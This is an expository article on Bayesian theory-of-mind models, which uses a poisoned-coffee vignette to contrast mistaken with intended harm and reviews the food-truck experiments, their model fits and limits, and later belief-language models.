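# Telling mistaken harm from intended harm by inferring beliefs and desires together

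## How one harmful act can be explained by a belief or by a desire

Theory of mind is the ability to explain and predict what others do from what they believe and want. This is hard when someone causes harm, because the same act can come from different beliefs and desires. Suppose a woman stirs white powder into a colleague's coffee, and he dies because the powder is poison. She may have thought it was sugar and meant to be kind, or she may have known it was poison and wanted him dead. To tell a mistake from a murder, an observer must infer both what she believed and what she wanted from what she did. Bayesian theory of mind (BToM) is a family of models from cognitive science that treat this inference as a probability calculation.

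In a case from moral psychology, described by Young and Waytz (2013) in *Mind attribution is for morality*, Grace is touring a chemical factory with a co-worker. She stops to pour coffee and spoons poison into the co-worker's cup from a container mislabelled "sugar". In a companion story, the container is labelled "poison" but holds sugar, so Grace believes she is serving poison but hurts nobody. In *The neural basis of the interaction between theory of mind and moral judgment*, Young, Cushman and colleagues (2007) asked whether criminality depends on the harm an act causes or on the agent's belief that it will cause harm. Experimenters who use such stories state Grace's belief in the text, but outside a story the observer has to infer what the agent believes.

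### Beliefs, desires and choices

Grace is the agent, the person who acts. The observer is whoever watches her, or reconstructs the episode later, and infers her mental states. Her beliefs are the probabilities she assigns to possible states of the world; she might be 95% sure that the jar holds sugar. Her desires are how much she values each possible outcome, which the models represent as a number called a utility or reward. A percept is anything she has seen or been told that bears on her beliefs, and the relevant percept here is the label. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) defines belief and desire in this way and uses percepts to connect the world to beliefs. When the agent sees something, she raises the probability of the worlds in which she was likely to see it.

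Baker and colleagues also give an everyday example of how different beliefs and desires can explain the same act. Harold walks to the campus library on a Sunday and finds it locked. The most obvious explanation is that he wanted a book and wrongly believed the library was open. He may instead have been nearly certain that it was closed, but needed the book so badly that a slim chance was worth the walk. If he is carrying a book due back tomorrow, he may have known the library was closed and come to use the night drop box. A stronger desire can make up for a weaker belief, so the walk alone does not show how strong each was. Baker and colleagues point out that circumstances help, since the desperate explanation is more plausible if Harold arrives at midnight on a Saturday than at noon on a Tuesday.

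To get from mental states to acts, the observer needs some assumption about how agents choose. The usual one is softmax choice, on which better actions are likelier but not certain:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × expected utility of the action)

The expected utility of an action is the value of each outcome weighted by the probability the agent gives it, so it depends on both her desires and her beliefs. The parameter β sets how reliably she picks the best action. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, use the same rule, with α in place of β, and note that the agent chooses at random when the parameter is zero and always takes the best option when it is infinite. Between two options, only the difference in expected utility matters. If pouring and not pouring are worth the same to Grace, she pours with probability 0.5. If pouring looks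 6.9 units worse to her, she pours about once in a thousand times when β is 1 and about once in a million when β is 2.

Grace's choice need not itself be random. Economists use the same formula to estimate preferences from choices. As Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, economists assume that the agent responds to things the observer cannot see, so a definite choice looks random to the observer. For example, the colleague may have asked for sugar, or Grace may have been in a hurry. An observer who knows neither can only assign a probability to the pour.

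These terms distinguish three ways Grace might have caused the death. If she neither wanted nor expected it, because she was ignorant or mistaken, it is a false-belief harm. If she wanted it, either for its own sake or to get something else (his job, say), she had a hostile goal. If she expected the death and accepted it without aiming at it, it is a side-effect harm. For example, she might have wanted to get rid of the powder before an inspector arrived and tipped it into the nearest cup, knowing the victim would drink from it. In that case she has the same true belief as a poisoner but no more desire for his death than someone who made a mistake, so an observer who considered only her belief, or only her desire, would misclassify her.

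### Four explanations of the pour

Bayes' rule gives the probability of each explanation once the act is known. The prior is the probability of an explanation before the observer takes account of the act, and the likelihood is the probability of the act if that explanation is true. The observer multiplies the two for every explanation, then divides each product by the total so that the results add up to one. These results are the posteriors, the probabilities of the explanations given the act.

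Crossing two goals (harmless or hostile) with two beliefs (the powder is sugar, or it is poison) gives four explanations. The numbers that follow are illustrative; nobody measured them. Let a hostile goal have a prior of 0.02, which leaves 0.98 for harmless goals. To keep the arithmetic short, Grace is simply convinced of one thing or the other about the powder. She believes "sugar" with probability 0.95 if the jar has a sugar label and with probability 0.05 if the label reads "toxic", since people do sometimes misread a label or fail to look. Assume too that her goal has no influence on her belief, so that the prior of each pair is the product of its parts. (A poisoner who had gone looking for poison would break this assumption.)

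The likelihood that Grace pours the powder depends on both her belief and her desire. If she means no harm, she pours with probability 0.5 when she believes the powder is sugar and 0.001 when she believes it is poison. If she wants to harm the man and believes it is poison, she pours with probability 0.5, because she has the means but may fear getting caught. If she wants to harm him but believes it is sugar, the probability is 0.1, because she has little reason to sweeten his coffee.

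Take the jar labelled "toxic". The four products are:

- harmless, believes sugar: 0.98 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.0245
- harmless, believes poison: 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.0009
- hostile, believes poison: 0.02 × 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.0095
- hostile, believes sugar: 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0001

They total about 0.035. Dividing by that total gives a probability of about 27% for "hostile and knew" (0.0095) and about 70% for an honest mistake (0.0245). The table compares this result with two variations, one with a sugar label and one with a higher prior for hostility.

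| Explanation | Sugar label, hostile prior 0.02 | Toxic label, hostile prior 0.02 | Toxic label, hostile prior 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, believed sugar (honest mistake) | 99.5% | 69.9% | 17.1% |
| Harmless, believed poison | 0.01% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hostile, believed poison (hostile and knew) | 0.1% | 27.1% | 81.4% |
| Hostile, believed sugar | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.9% |

With the sugar label, the probability of "hostile and knew" is about 0.1%. The probability that Grace has any hostile goal falls from 2% before the pour to about 0.5% after it because, under these numbers, people with harmless goals are more likely to sweeten a colleague's coffee. Most of that 0.5% is the case where Grace hates the man but kills him by accident. An observer who considered only her feelings would find her guilty of his death in that case.

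In this example, misreading a label is more common (one in twenty) than wanting to kill a colleague (one in fifty). That is why the figure is only 27%, which many readers will find low because she spooned the powder out of a jar marked "toxic".

Before the pour, with the toxic label in view, there is a 93% probability that Grace has harmless goals and knows the jar holds poison. Such a person is expected to leave the jar alone, so the pour lowers that probability to 2.7%. The probability shifts to the two explanations under which pouring was reasonably likely, that she is hostile and knew about the poison or that she is harmless and didn't. The pour has a probability of 0.5 under each, so it doesn't change their ratio. That ratio is the prior odds of hostility (0.02/0.98) times the odds that she believed "poison" (0.95/0.05), or about 0.39. Replacing the sugar label with the toxic one multiplies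 the ratio by 361. Changing the act's likelihood has a much smaller effect. Even if a hostile Grace who knew were certain to pour, the probability of that explanation would rise only from 27% to about 43%.

The prior matters as much as the label. If the prior for a hostile goal rises to 0.2, perhaps because the two had quarrelled over money that morning, the 27% becomes about 81%. The two explanations are equally probable at a prior of 0.05. So two observers who agree about the jar, the label and the spoon can calculate correctly and still reach opposite verdicts, because they started with different views of Grace or of people in general. Evidence about whether she could read the label, or about her relationship with the man who died, might settle their disagreement, but more detail about how she stirred will not.

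### Inferring only one of the two

An observer can simplify the calculation by assuming that agents believe what is true. The powder is poison, so he concludes that Grace believed it was poison, which eliminates two of the four rows. The remaining rows have weights of 0.98 × 0.001 for harmless goals and 0.02 × 0.5 for a hostile one, which makes the probability of hostility 91%. Because the label no longer affects the result, the probability is 91% whether Grace trusted a jar marked "sugar" or poured from one marked "toxic", although the joint calculation gave a 99.5% chance of an honest mistake in the first case.

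When someone with harmless desires causes harm by mistake, only their false belief makes the act sensible. An observer who leaves out that belief has to find a desire that would make the actual outcome worth choosing, and for a harmful outcome that desire is usually hostile. More data makes this error worse. If Grace stirs the same powder into a second cup before anyone falls ill, and the observer treats the two acts as separate choices, the probability he assigns to a hostile desire rises from 91% to 99.98%. An observer who takes the sugar label into account and infers belief and desire together still assigns a 99.8% probability to an honest mistake.

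The same error arises where nobody is hurt. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, describe a person who wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly. She wrongly believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving by the left edge reappears on the right, and so she prefers the path that goes left. An observer who knows that the grid does not wrap, and assumes that she knows it too, concludes that she must greatly value something on the left. To avoid this error, Marklund and Van Roy score each path by the reward along it plus the person's own estimate of the reward that will follow, whether or not that estimate is accurate. They prove that, if two axioms hold, a reward function that fits all her preferences between paths in this way also expresses what she really wants. This result relies on a large set of comparisons, but someone judging a single poisoning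 has only one act to go on.

An observer who assumes that people's beliefs are true cannot reliably explain mistaken harm as random error, the kind of lapse that softmax choice allows for. Evans and colleagues argue that people depart from the best action systematically, and that an observer who models these departures as unstructured noise risks getting their preferences wrong. For example, a model may predict well when someone who wishes to quit will smoke, yet still miss what the smoker values. False beliefs also cause systematic errors. Someone who has taken poison for sugar will do so again at the next cup, whereas random slips seldom repeat themselves, so an observer who allows only for slips ends up attributing the harm to desire.

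Fixing the desire produces the opposite mistake. If the observer assumes that Grace means well, he excludes the two hostile rows. With the toxic label, he compares 0.05 × 0.5 for "believed sugar" with 0.95 × 0.001 for "believed poison", and finds a 96% probability that she took the powder for sugar. He would reach the same conclusion if Grace had read the label and meant to kill. No act can count as evidence of hostility, because his assumption rules hostility out. The more plainly an act would be wrong for someone who understood it, the more firmly he concludes that she did not understand. A second cup from the toxic jar ought to worry him, but it raises the probability that she believed the powder was sugar to 99.99%.

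Joint inference avoids these errors by letting both belief and desire vary, but its answer is less tidy because it spreads probability over pairs of belief and desire. In one of Evans and colleagues' examples, an agent takes a roundabout route to a vegetarian café, and a nearby noodle shop is closed. One explanation is that she wanted noodles and did not know about the closure. If she firmly believed that the shop was open, her route fits best with a strong liking for noodles. If she did not believe it, her liking for noodles makes no difference to how well the route fits. News about a belief can therefore change the estimate of a desire, and vice versa. If a witness reports that Grace read the word "toxic" aloud, the probability that she was hostile toward the man rises sharply, even though the report does not mention her feelings about him.

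Developmental psychologists had long asked when children learn to allow for false beliefs. In the false-belief task, a child predicts where someone will look for an object that has been moved since that person last saw it, and the right answer is its old location. Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026), in *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, consider a hypothetical three-year-old who cannot represent false beliefs. Such an observer could not explain a harmful act as an honest mistake. Early mathematical models had the same restriction. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, inferred an agent's goal by inverting a model of rational action, a method they developed as inverse planning in *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009). The agents in their 2009 models could see everything around them, so their beliefs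 always matched the facts. This assumption works in an open maze, and Baker and colleagues described it as a limiting case of a more general scheme with separate beliefs. Their 2011 paper modelled both beliefs and desires, and Baker (2012), in a thesis also titled *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, extended the approach to agents that chase and flee one another. According to Chandra and colleagues, probabilistic models like these are now the dominant way to formalise theory of mind, but each covers a particular agent in a particular task. The coffee calculation is limited in the same way, because someone first had to decide that only two goals, two beliefs and a label mattered.

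## The food-truck experiments and the model they tested

The coffee calculation had one act, two goals and two beliefs, but most behaviour takes many steps, and people learn things along the way that change what they do next. Baker and colleagues modelled such behaviour in 2011 and compared the model's output with the judgements of people who had watched the same scenes. In 2017, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues published a fuller analysis and a second experiment in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*.

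The scene is a university campus at lunchtime. Three food trucks come there, one Korean, one Lebanese and one Mexican, but there are only two parking spots, so at least one truck is always missing. A student comes out of his office and sees the Korean truck in the near spot. A building blocks his view of the far one. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building until he can see the Lebanese truck in the far spot. Then he walks back and buys his lunch at the Korean truck.

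People who watch this tend to conclude that the student likes Mexican food best and thought the Mexican truck was behind the building. That truck isn't on campus, so an observer who considered only the things in the scene would never find the student's goal. The student acted on a false belief, and the observer has to infer both the belief and the desire from a walk that ended somewhere else. The mistake only made the student walk farther, but the observer's problem has the same form as in the case of Grace and the powder.

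### How the model student plans

The model represents the student as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard way to describe an agent who acts step by step. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, and "partially observable" means that the agent sees only part of that state.

The campus is a grid of squares. Its state consists of the student's location, which he always knows, and the arrangement of the trucks, which he may not know. At each step he can move north, south, east or west, stay where he is, or eat.

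The student's view depends on where he stands. For each square, the model calculates the region visible from there in every direction, with buildings blocking the view. If a parking spot lies in that region, the student learns what is in it. In 2011, Baker and colleagues also allowed for lapses of attention with a parameter ν, the probability that the student fails to notice something in plain view. A value of 0.1 best fitted people's judgements. A similar lapse could make Grace miss a label that was facing her.

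The student begins with a probability for each arrangement of trucks and updates it by Bayes' rule at every step:

b_t(y) ∝ P(o_t | x_t, y) × b_{t−1}(y)

Here y is a possible arrangement, x_t is where he is standing at time t, o_t is what he sees from there, and b is his degree of belief. Suppose he starts 60% sure that the far spot holds the Mexican truck and gives a 20% chance each to the Lebanese truck and an empty space. While the building blocks his view, he would see the same things under all three arrangements, so his beliefs don't change. When he rounds the corner and sees the Lebanese truck, only one arrangement could have produced that view, so its probability rises to 100%.

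The model represents his desires as the rewards he would get from eating at each truck. In the 2011 model, these rewards ranged from −20 to 100 in steps of 20, and each action subtracted 1 from his total reward. Seven possible values for each of three trucks give 343 possible sets of desires. The rewards stay fixed during the walk, and the episode ends when he eats.

For any combination of beliefs and desires, the model then calculates the expected utility of each action, taking into account later steps and what the student might learn from them. The student chooses by softmax at every step. He looks behind the building only because he may get a better lunch, since the model includes no separate desire for information. Baker and colleagues point out that this is enough to produce quite natural searching. For example, if the wall had a window closer to the student than the corner, the model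 would in some cases predict that he goes to the window first.

### Running the plan backwards

The observer knows the walk and wants the mental states behind it. For a single action, Baker and colleagues write the posterior as a product of four terms:

Pr(B, D, P, S | A) ∝ Pr(A | B₁, D) × Pr(B₁ | P, B₀) × Pr(P | S) × Pr(B₀, D, S)

A is the action, D the agent's desires, P the percept and S the situation. B consists of the agent's beliefs before the percept, B₀, and after it, B₁. The last term is the prior, the probability of those initial beliefs and desires in that situation. Pr(P | S) is the probability that an agent in that situation would have the proposed percept. Pr(B₁ | P, B₀) is the probability that the percept would change the agent's beliefs from B₀ to B₁, and Pr(A | B₁, D) is the softmax probability of the action given the updated beliefs and the desires. For a longer walk, the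 model repeats the belief update and the choice of action at each step.

The coffee calculation combined the terms for percepts and beliefs into one number, the 0.95 probability that Grace believes a jar labelled "toxic" holds poison. Separating them shows which term each piece of evidence bears on. A photograph showing that the label faced the wall bears on her percept, while testimony that she had taken sugar from that jar every day for a year bears on her initial belief. Either can support the conclusion that she made a mistake, even without more evidence about how she felt.

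Beliefs depend on what the agent saw and influence what the agent does, so an observer can reason from either one. If the student walks around the building and does not return, even an observer who cannot see the far parking spot can conclude that a truck is there and that the student likes it better than the Korean one.

Baker and colleagues use "joint inference" to claim that an observer's conclusions about belief and desire depend on each other. They do not claim that people consider every combination at once, as their program does. People might guess the beliefs, infer desires from the walk, and then use those desires to revise the guess. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (2023) applies a different inference method to the food trucks and also concludes that the student's favourite food is Mexican, so the result does not depend on one particular program.

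### When the detour is worth taking

A simplified version of the student's choice shows how belief and desire trade off. Let U_K and U_M be the rewards for Korean and Mexican food, and let p be the probability he gives to finding the Mexican truck at the far spot. Reaching the Korean truck subtracts a from his total reward, reaching the far spot subtracts d, and returning from there to the Korean truck subtracts e. Assume he learns whether the Mexican truck is at the far spot only when he arrives, and goes back for Korean food if it isn't.

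- Going straight to the Korean truck is worth U_K − a.
- Going to look is worth p(U_M − d) + (1 − p)(U_K − d − e).

Looking is the better choice when

p(U_M − U_K + e) > d + e − a

The left-hand side is the chance that the Mexican truck is there, multiplied by what he gains if it is: a better lunch and no return trip. The right-hand side is the extra walking he does if he has to come back. The table gives the smallest p that justifies the detour for several strengths of preference. In the short detour, a = 3, d = 8 and e = 7. In the long one, d = 12 and e = 11.

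| How much more he values Mexican food (U_M − U_K) | Short detour: p must exceed | Long detour: p must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| 33 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 53 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| 113 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

A student with a mild preference for Mexican food will walk around the building only if he is fairly confident of finding it, while one who loves it will go on a one-in-five chance. As with Harold's walk to the library, the detour shows only that belief and desire were together strong enough. If the difference in preference is below 5, no belief would justify even the short detour, because the far spot is 5 steps further than the near one.

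Suppose an observer thinks the difference is equally likely to be 13 or 53, and p is equally likely to be 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. If the student always takes the better option, he makes the short detour in six of the ten combinations, two with the mild preference and four with the strong one. Seeing him set off around the building therefore raises the observer's probability of a strong preference from 50% to 67%, and the average estimate of p from 0.5 to 0.67. If a friend then reports that the student gave the Mexican truck only a 30% chance, the observer can rule out the mild preference; if the friend instead reports that he only slightly prefers Mexican food, p must have been 0.7 or 0.9.

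Softmax choice makes these thresholds gradual. With a difference of 13 and p at 0.5, looking is 2 units worse than going straight. If he made a single choice between the two routes with β = 1, he would still go and look about 12% of the time.

When the student passes the Korean truck, he might be hoping for either of the others. But after reaching the Lebanese truck, he gives up e to go back, which makes sense only if he values Korean food over Lebanese by more than 7. So he was not looking for Lebanese food, and the only remaining reason for the detour is that he hoped to find the truck that wasn't there.

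The same trade-off applies to Grace. Suppose she wishes her colleague no harm, gains s from sweetening his coffee, would lose h if he died, and thinks the powder is poison with probability q. Pouring it makes sense to her if (1 − q)s > qh. If h is a thousand times s, she pours only when q is below about 0.1%, but if h is ten times s, she pours whenever q is below about 9%. A caring person who was sure the powder was safe and a callous one who had doubts would therefore both pour it, without either wanting him dead.

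### The ratings of sixteen observers

To compare the model with people, Baker and colleagues made 78 short animations of students on campus. They varied the student's starting point, the shape of the building, the path, and whether the far spot held a truck. Some animations stopped at the moment the student could first see the far spot, and others continued until he ate. The display shaded whatever the student could not see, so observers knew what was in his view. His name and colour changed between animations so that people would not carry over what they had learned about an earlier student.

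Observers used a seven-point scale to rate how much the student liked each truck. They also rated how strongly he had believed, before setting off, that the far spot held the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing. A court similarly asks what someone thought at the time. Seventeen people from a subject pool at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) took part, and the researchers excluded one man who had misunderstood the instructions.

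The average ratings matched the model's predictions in some detail. When the student went straight to the Korean truck, people concluded that he probably liked it best, but they learned little about his other preferences or what he thought was behind the building. When he looked, found the Lebanese truck and came back, they rated Mexican food highest and Lebanese lowest. When he looked, found an empty space and came back, they couldn't tell which of the two missing trucks he had wanted. In animations that stopped at the corner, the student paused for one frame as the far spot came into view. Baker and colleagues found that if a truck was there, people took the pause as weak evidence that it was not the one he had hoped for. If the spot was empty, they learned nothing from the pause about which truck he wanted.

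The main measure of fit is the correlation between the model's predictions and the average ratings. A correlation of 1 means the two lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. In 2011 the full model reached 0.90 for desires and 0.76 for beliefs. Squaring these correlations shows that the model accounts for roughly 81% of the variation in the desire ratings and 58% in the belief ratings. The 2017 analysis of the same task gave 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs.

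The researchers also tested simpler models to find out which parts of the full model mattered. The last column of the table covers the second experiment, which was about carts the observer cannot see.

| Model | Desires, 2011 | Beliefs, 2011 | Desires, 2017 | Beliefs, 2017 | Unseen carts, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full BToM | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| TrueBelief: the agent knows where everything is | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
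| NoObs: the agent never updates its beliefs | 0.61 | 0.39 | – | – | – |
| NoCost: walking is free | – | – | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| MotionHeuristic: direction of movement only | – | – | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The inequality for the detour helps explain why the reduced models fail. In TrueBelief, the student knows that the Mexican truck is absent, so p is zero and looking is never worthwhile. The model has to treat his walk around the building as an error and cannot connect it with a desire for Mexican food. The same assumption, that the agent knows the true situation, led the observer in the coffee example to mistake an accident for a murder. In NoCost, a, d and e are all zero, so any p above zero justifies a look at the far spot, and an observer can infer almost nothing from the detour about how confident the student was.

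In NoObs, the student can have false beliefs, but his beliefs never change. If he goes around the building and comes back, the model can explain the turn only by attributing very implausible beliefs to him. Leaving beliefs out or holding them fixed also made the estimates of desire worse.

### Inferring what the student saw

In the second experiment in the 2017 paper, Baker and colleagues reversed the observer's position by hiding the food carts from the observer and letting the agent see them when they were in his line of sight. The three carts, Afghani, Burmese and Colombian, could be in any order across three places, north, west and east. Participants knew that the agent liked Afghani food best and Colombian least, and that he would keep searching until he found the best cart that was open. The Afghani and Burmese carts could each be open or closed, so with six possible arrangements of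 the carts there were 24 possible worlds.

In one scenario the agent starts with the north spot in view, walks to where he can see the west spot, then comes back and eats at the north one. An observer can work out where all three carts are. The agent left the north spot to look for something better, so that spot didn't have an open Afghani cart. He came back without checking the east, so he must have seen that the Afghani cart was in the west and closed. So the Burmese cart is in the north and the Colombian cart is in the east. People overwhelmingly chose this arrangement, and so did the model.

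The researchers recruited 200 people online and analysed the answers of 176, because a server error had affected the other 24. Each person judged six arrangements in each of 19 scenarios. The model's correlation with the 114 average judgements was 0.91, well above those of the simpler models. Longer paths did not always make people more certain. When the agent doubled back repeatedly, several combinations of open and closed carts could explain its path, and both the model and the participants spread probability across those combinations.

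This experiment gives better evidence than the first that people reason about what an agent has seen, because the simple motion rule performs much worse in it. But it does not test joint inference of beliefs and desires, because the participants already knew what the agent wanted. The equivalent in a suspicious death would be knowing for certain how Grace felt about her colleague and having to work out only what she saw when she looked in the cupboard.

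### How much the fits establish

The 2011 and 2017 food-truck results come from the same people, so the later results are not a replication. Both papers describe 78 scenarios and 17 participants, six women and eleven men, with one man excluded. Baker's 2012 thesis also reports these participants. The food-truck ratings of beliefs and desires therefore come from 16 people at one university. The 176 people in the experiment on unseen carts are a separate sample.

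The two analyses used different parts of the data. In 2011, Baker and colleagues dropped the animations that stopped at the corner, because many participants said these had confused them, and analysed the other 54. The 2017 analysis restored them but left out five scenarios in which the student took the longer way around the building despite having a shorter one. No belief or desire in the model makes that route sensible, and such trials accounted for most of the largest gaps between the model and people in the 2011 plots. The correlations hardly differ between the two analyses, so they do not depend much on either choice. But the 2017 figures cover how people explain efficient behaviour, and accidents often involve people who are flustered, tired or clumsy.

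The 0.91 correlation for desires also shows only that the model captured broad patterns in people's ratings. Baker and colleagues sorted the 73 remaining scenarios into seven types, according to what the student did and whether the far spot held a truck. People's desire ratings differed between types but barely changed within them. Once the researchers controlled for type, the model's correlation with the desire ratings was only 0.07, with an uncertainty range that included zero. Belief ratings did vary within types, and the corresponding correlation was 0.28, so the model captured some of the effect of small changes in the layout.

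All these figures compare the model with people's average ratings. If eight observers were sure that the student expected the Mexican truck and eight were sure that he didn't, their average would match a model that put the probability at 50%, although none of them held that view. The correlation can also be high when the model's numbers are wrong. A model that made every belief twice as strong as people did would still correlate perfectly with their ratings, but the difference between 40% and 80% matters to an observer deciding whether a death was an accident.

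*Satisficing Mentalizing* (2019) makes the broader criticism that models of this family were designed for their particular scenarios, and that researchers often chose the parameters to maximise the correlation with people's judgments. The 2017 analysis partly addresses this. Baker and colleagues split the scenarios at random 100,000 times, set the parameters on one part and measured the fit on the other, which reduces the risk that a model succeeds only because it was tuned to the answers. The test cannot show whether the model would work outside the campus, since the researchers chose the grid, the trucks and the possible beliefs in advance. Later work has moved to other settings. For example, Tenenbaum and colleagues used a puzzle with doors and keys to study statements about belief in *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024).

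MotionHeuristic, the rule based on movement, challenges the belief results more directly. It has no beliefs, desires or plans in it, and calculates ratings by weighting the student's movement towards or away from each truck. On the main measure of fit, it scored 0.77 for beliefs, against 0.78 for the full model, although its predictions fell into two clusters with little variation inside either, so it missed the finer differences. Baker and colleagues reply that it was the worst of all the models on desires, did poorly on the unseen carts, and needed new weights for each experiment (ten for the first and 48 for the second). These are good reasons to prefer the full model as an account of all the judgements together. But the belief ratings in the first experiment, taken alone, leave open whether people reasoned about the student's mind or relied on a cue such as "he went towards that spot,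 so he thought a truck was there". The equivalent cue for Grace would be "she took it from that jar, so she knew what was in it", which fails when the label is wrong.

Richardson, Baker and colleagues (2012), in *The Development of Joint Belief-Desire Inferences*, tested a similar scene on new participants, 54 adults and about 100 children aged three to six. Each person watched a film in which a hungry bunny knocks three fruits off a tree. One fruit stays in view, one rolls behind a wall and one falls off the platform. In the critical version, the bunny passes the visible fruit, looks behind the wall and comes back to the visible one, which suggests that its favourite is the fruit that fell off. The youngest children mostly named the fruit the bunny finally took. Older participants were more likely to choose the missing fruit.

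This supports the conclusion about the student with a separate sample, but it adds little about beliefs, because Richardson and colleagues asked only which fruit the bunny liked. For the adults, the full model's correlation was 0.94, while a model that ignored the bunny's beliefs reached 0.92. The difference across the three versions of the film is small because the bunny takes a simple route to the fruit it wants in two of them. Modeling beliefs makes a large difference only when the agent searches for something and fails to find it.

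Nobody in these scenes causes harm. The food-truck model starts from roughly equal probabilities for all the desires it considers, which is reasonable when the question is whether a stranger prefers Korean or Lebanese food. But equal probabilities suit hostility towards a colleague less well, because such hostility is rare, and in the coffee example raising its prior from 0.02 to 0.2 was enough to reverse the verdict. The experiments also gave every student a new name and colour, which removed the history that an observer of a suspicious death would want to know. They show that people can combine a student's path with what the student could see, but they did not test how people weigh an act against a strong prior belief about the person who did it.

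The experiments also could not test whether observers were right about the student's mind, because the researchers drew the paths and there was no real student whose beliefs they could check. The correlations measure agreement between the model and human observers, who might both be wrong about a real person. Baker and colleagues suggest that people may really plan efficiently when walking towards food, so observers' conclusions about it could often be accurate. They add that observers might also assume efficient planning where people plan badly, and credit them with more rationality than they have. An observer who did this when judging harm would see a purpose in a clumsy accident.

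### Why beliefs are harder to recover than desires

The full model matched people's ratings of desire better than their ratings of belief in both analyses. Baker and colleagues connect this with behaviour showing desires more directly than beliefs. For example, someone who wants a drink reaches for the glass, but no movement shows as directly what she believes is in it. They also note that infants can infer goals by five months, whereas the ability to attribute false beliefs appears later, in rudimentary form at about one and a half years and more robustly at about four.

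The detour inequality suggests another reason. Once the student has passed the Korean truck, seen the Lebanese one and turned back, the order of his preferences is clear: Mexican, Korean, Lebanese. His initial belief is much less clear. With the short detour, p could have been anything above 0.2 if he loved Mexican food, or above 0.6 if he only mildly preferred it. A longer detour raises the threshold for the mild preference from 0.6 to 0.83 but doesn't change the order of his preferences. This fits the 2017 finding that small changes in the layout affected people's judgements of belief much more than their judgements of desire, as the model predicted.

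The difference matters for harm because an excuse of mistake depends on the belief. If Grace's act shows that she wanted the powder in the coffee, an observer can be fairly sure of her immediate goal. But the movement of her hand doesn't show whether she thought the powder was sugar, and that belief separates an accident from a poisoning. Wu, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Rational inference of beliefs and desires from emotional expressions*, found a similar imbalance when observers judged people by their emotional reactions. In every condition, observers could infer what the person had wanted. When the person had watched an outcome without causing it, how well they could infer what she had believed depended on whether they saw her reaction to the expected outcome as well as to the actual one.

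## Later models tested on hidden keys, household videos and stories

In the food-truck experiments, observers could say only how strongly the student had expected each of three things at the far parking spot, but people usually describe beliefs in sentences, such as "she thought it was sugar" or "she must have known". Researchers have since built models that work with such sentences. They have also applied inverse planning to agents who plan badly, simulated people searching an apartment and real people finding their way through mazes.

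As with the food trucks, agreement with human observers doesn't show that a model is right about the agent. To check that, researchers need another way to know the agent's beliefs, such as programming them into a simulated agent or controlling what a real person can see. The first studies below, on sentences about belief, test only whether models agree with human observers.

### From a sentence to a probability

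The setting is a puzzle game called Doors, Keys & Gems. A player walks through a maze to collect one of four gems, some of which are behind coloured doors. A door opens only with a key of its own colour, each key works once, and some keys are inside closed boxes. The observer can see the maze and the player's moves but not inside the boxes.

Tenenbaum and colleagues first used the game with a player who knew what every box held. They asked 100 people to rate statements about her beliefs across 18 mazes. In one maze she picks up a red key, which only the circular gem requires, so people conclude that she wants that gem. She also needs a blue key to reach it, so when she walks past box 1, people conclude that she doesn't believe there is a blue key inside. The model's correlation with the average ratings was 0.92 for beliefs and 0.93 for goals. But because this player is never wrong about the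 boxes, working out what she believes is the same as working out what they contain.

*Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) removed that restriction. In its 20 mazes, the player may have no idea where the keys are, or may be confident but wrong. Its model, LaBToM, works in two steps.

First, a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, translates "she thinks the key is in box 1" into a formula made up of a believer, an attitude and a claim about the world. The attitude sets a threshold for the probability that the player assigns to the claim.

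| Wording | Probability the player must give the claim |
|---|---|
| could, might | at least 0.20 |
| may | at least 0.30 |
| likely | at least 0.70 |
| believes, thinks | at least 0.75 |
| should | at least 0.80 |
| certain, must | at least 0.95 |

The researchers took starting values from earlier studies of how people use these words, then adjusted those values to fit the ratings. In this scheme, knowing something means believing it and being right. About 91% of the language model's translations matched the researchers' own in meaning. When it wrote the probability comparisons directly, only 42% matched.

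If Grace was 70% sure the powder was sugar, then by these thresholds she thought it was likely to be sugar and also thought it might be poison. Both descriptions are correct, but a witness who reported only the first would make her sound innocent, while one who reported only the second would make her sound reckless.

The second step infers the player's goal together with the whole history of her beliefs:

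P(g, b₀…b_T, s₀…s_T | a₁…a_T, o₀…o_T) ∝ P(g, s₀, b₀) × ∏ P(b_t, a_t, s_t, o_t | b_{t−1}, s_{t−1})

Here g is the player's goal, b her beliefs, s the true state of the maze, a her actions and o what the observer sees. The program lists every combination of a goal, a set of initial beliefs and an arrangement of keys, between 120 and nearly 6,000 per maze, and follows each one move by move. If the player opens a box and finds it empty, she rules out every arrangement that put a key there. At each move, the program multiplies each combination's weight by the softmax probability of her action under that combination.

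Each combination contains a history, so the model can evaluate a sentence about the past separately from one about the present. Suppose the player heads for box 3 and finds it empty. The sentence "the player thought that the blue key must be in box 3" becomes more probable as she approaches, and it stays probable after she opens the box, even though she no longer believes the key is there. Grace's case needs the same distinction, because she knows that the powder was poison by the time anyone questions her.

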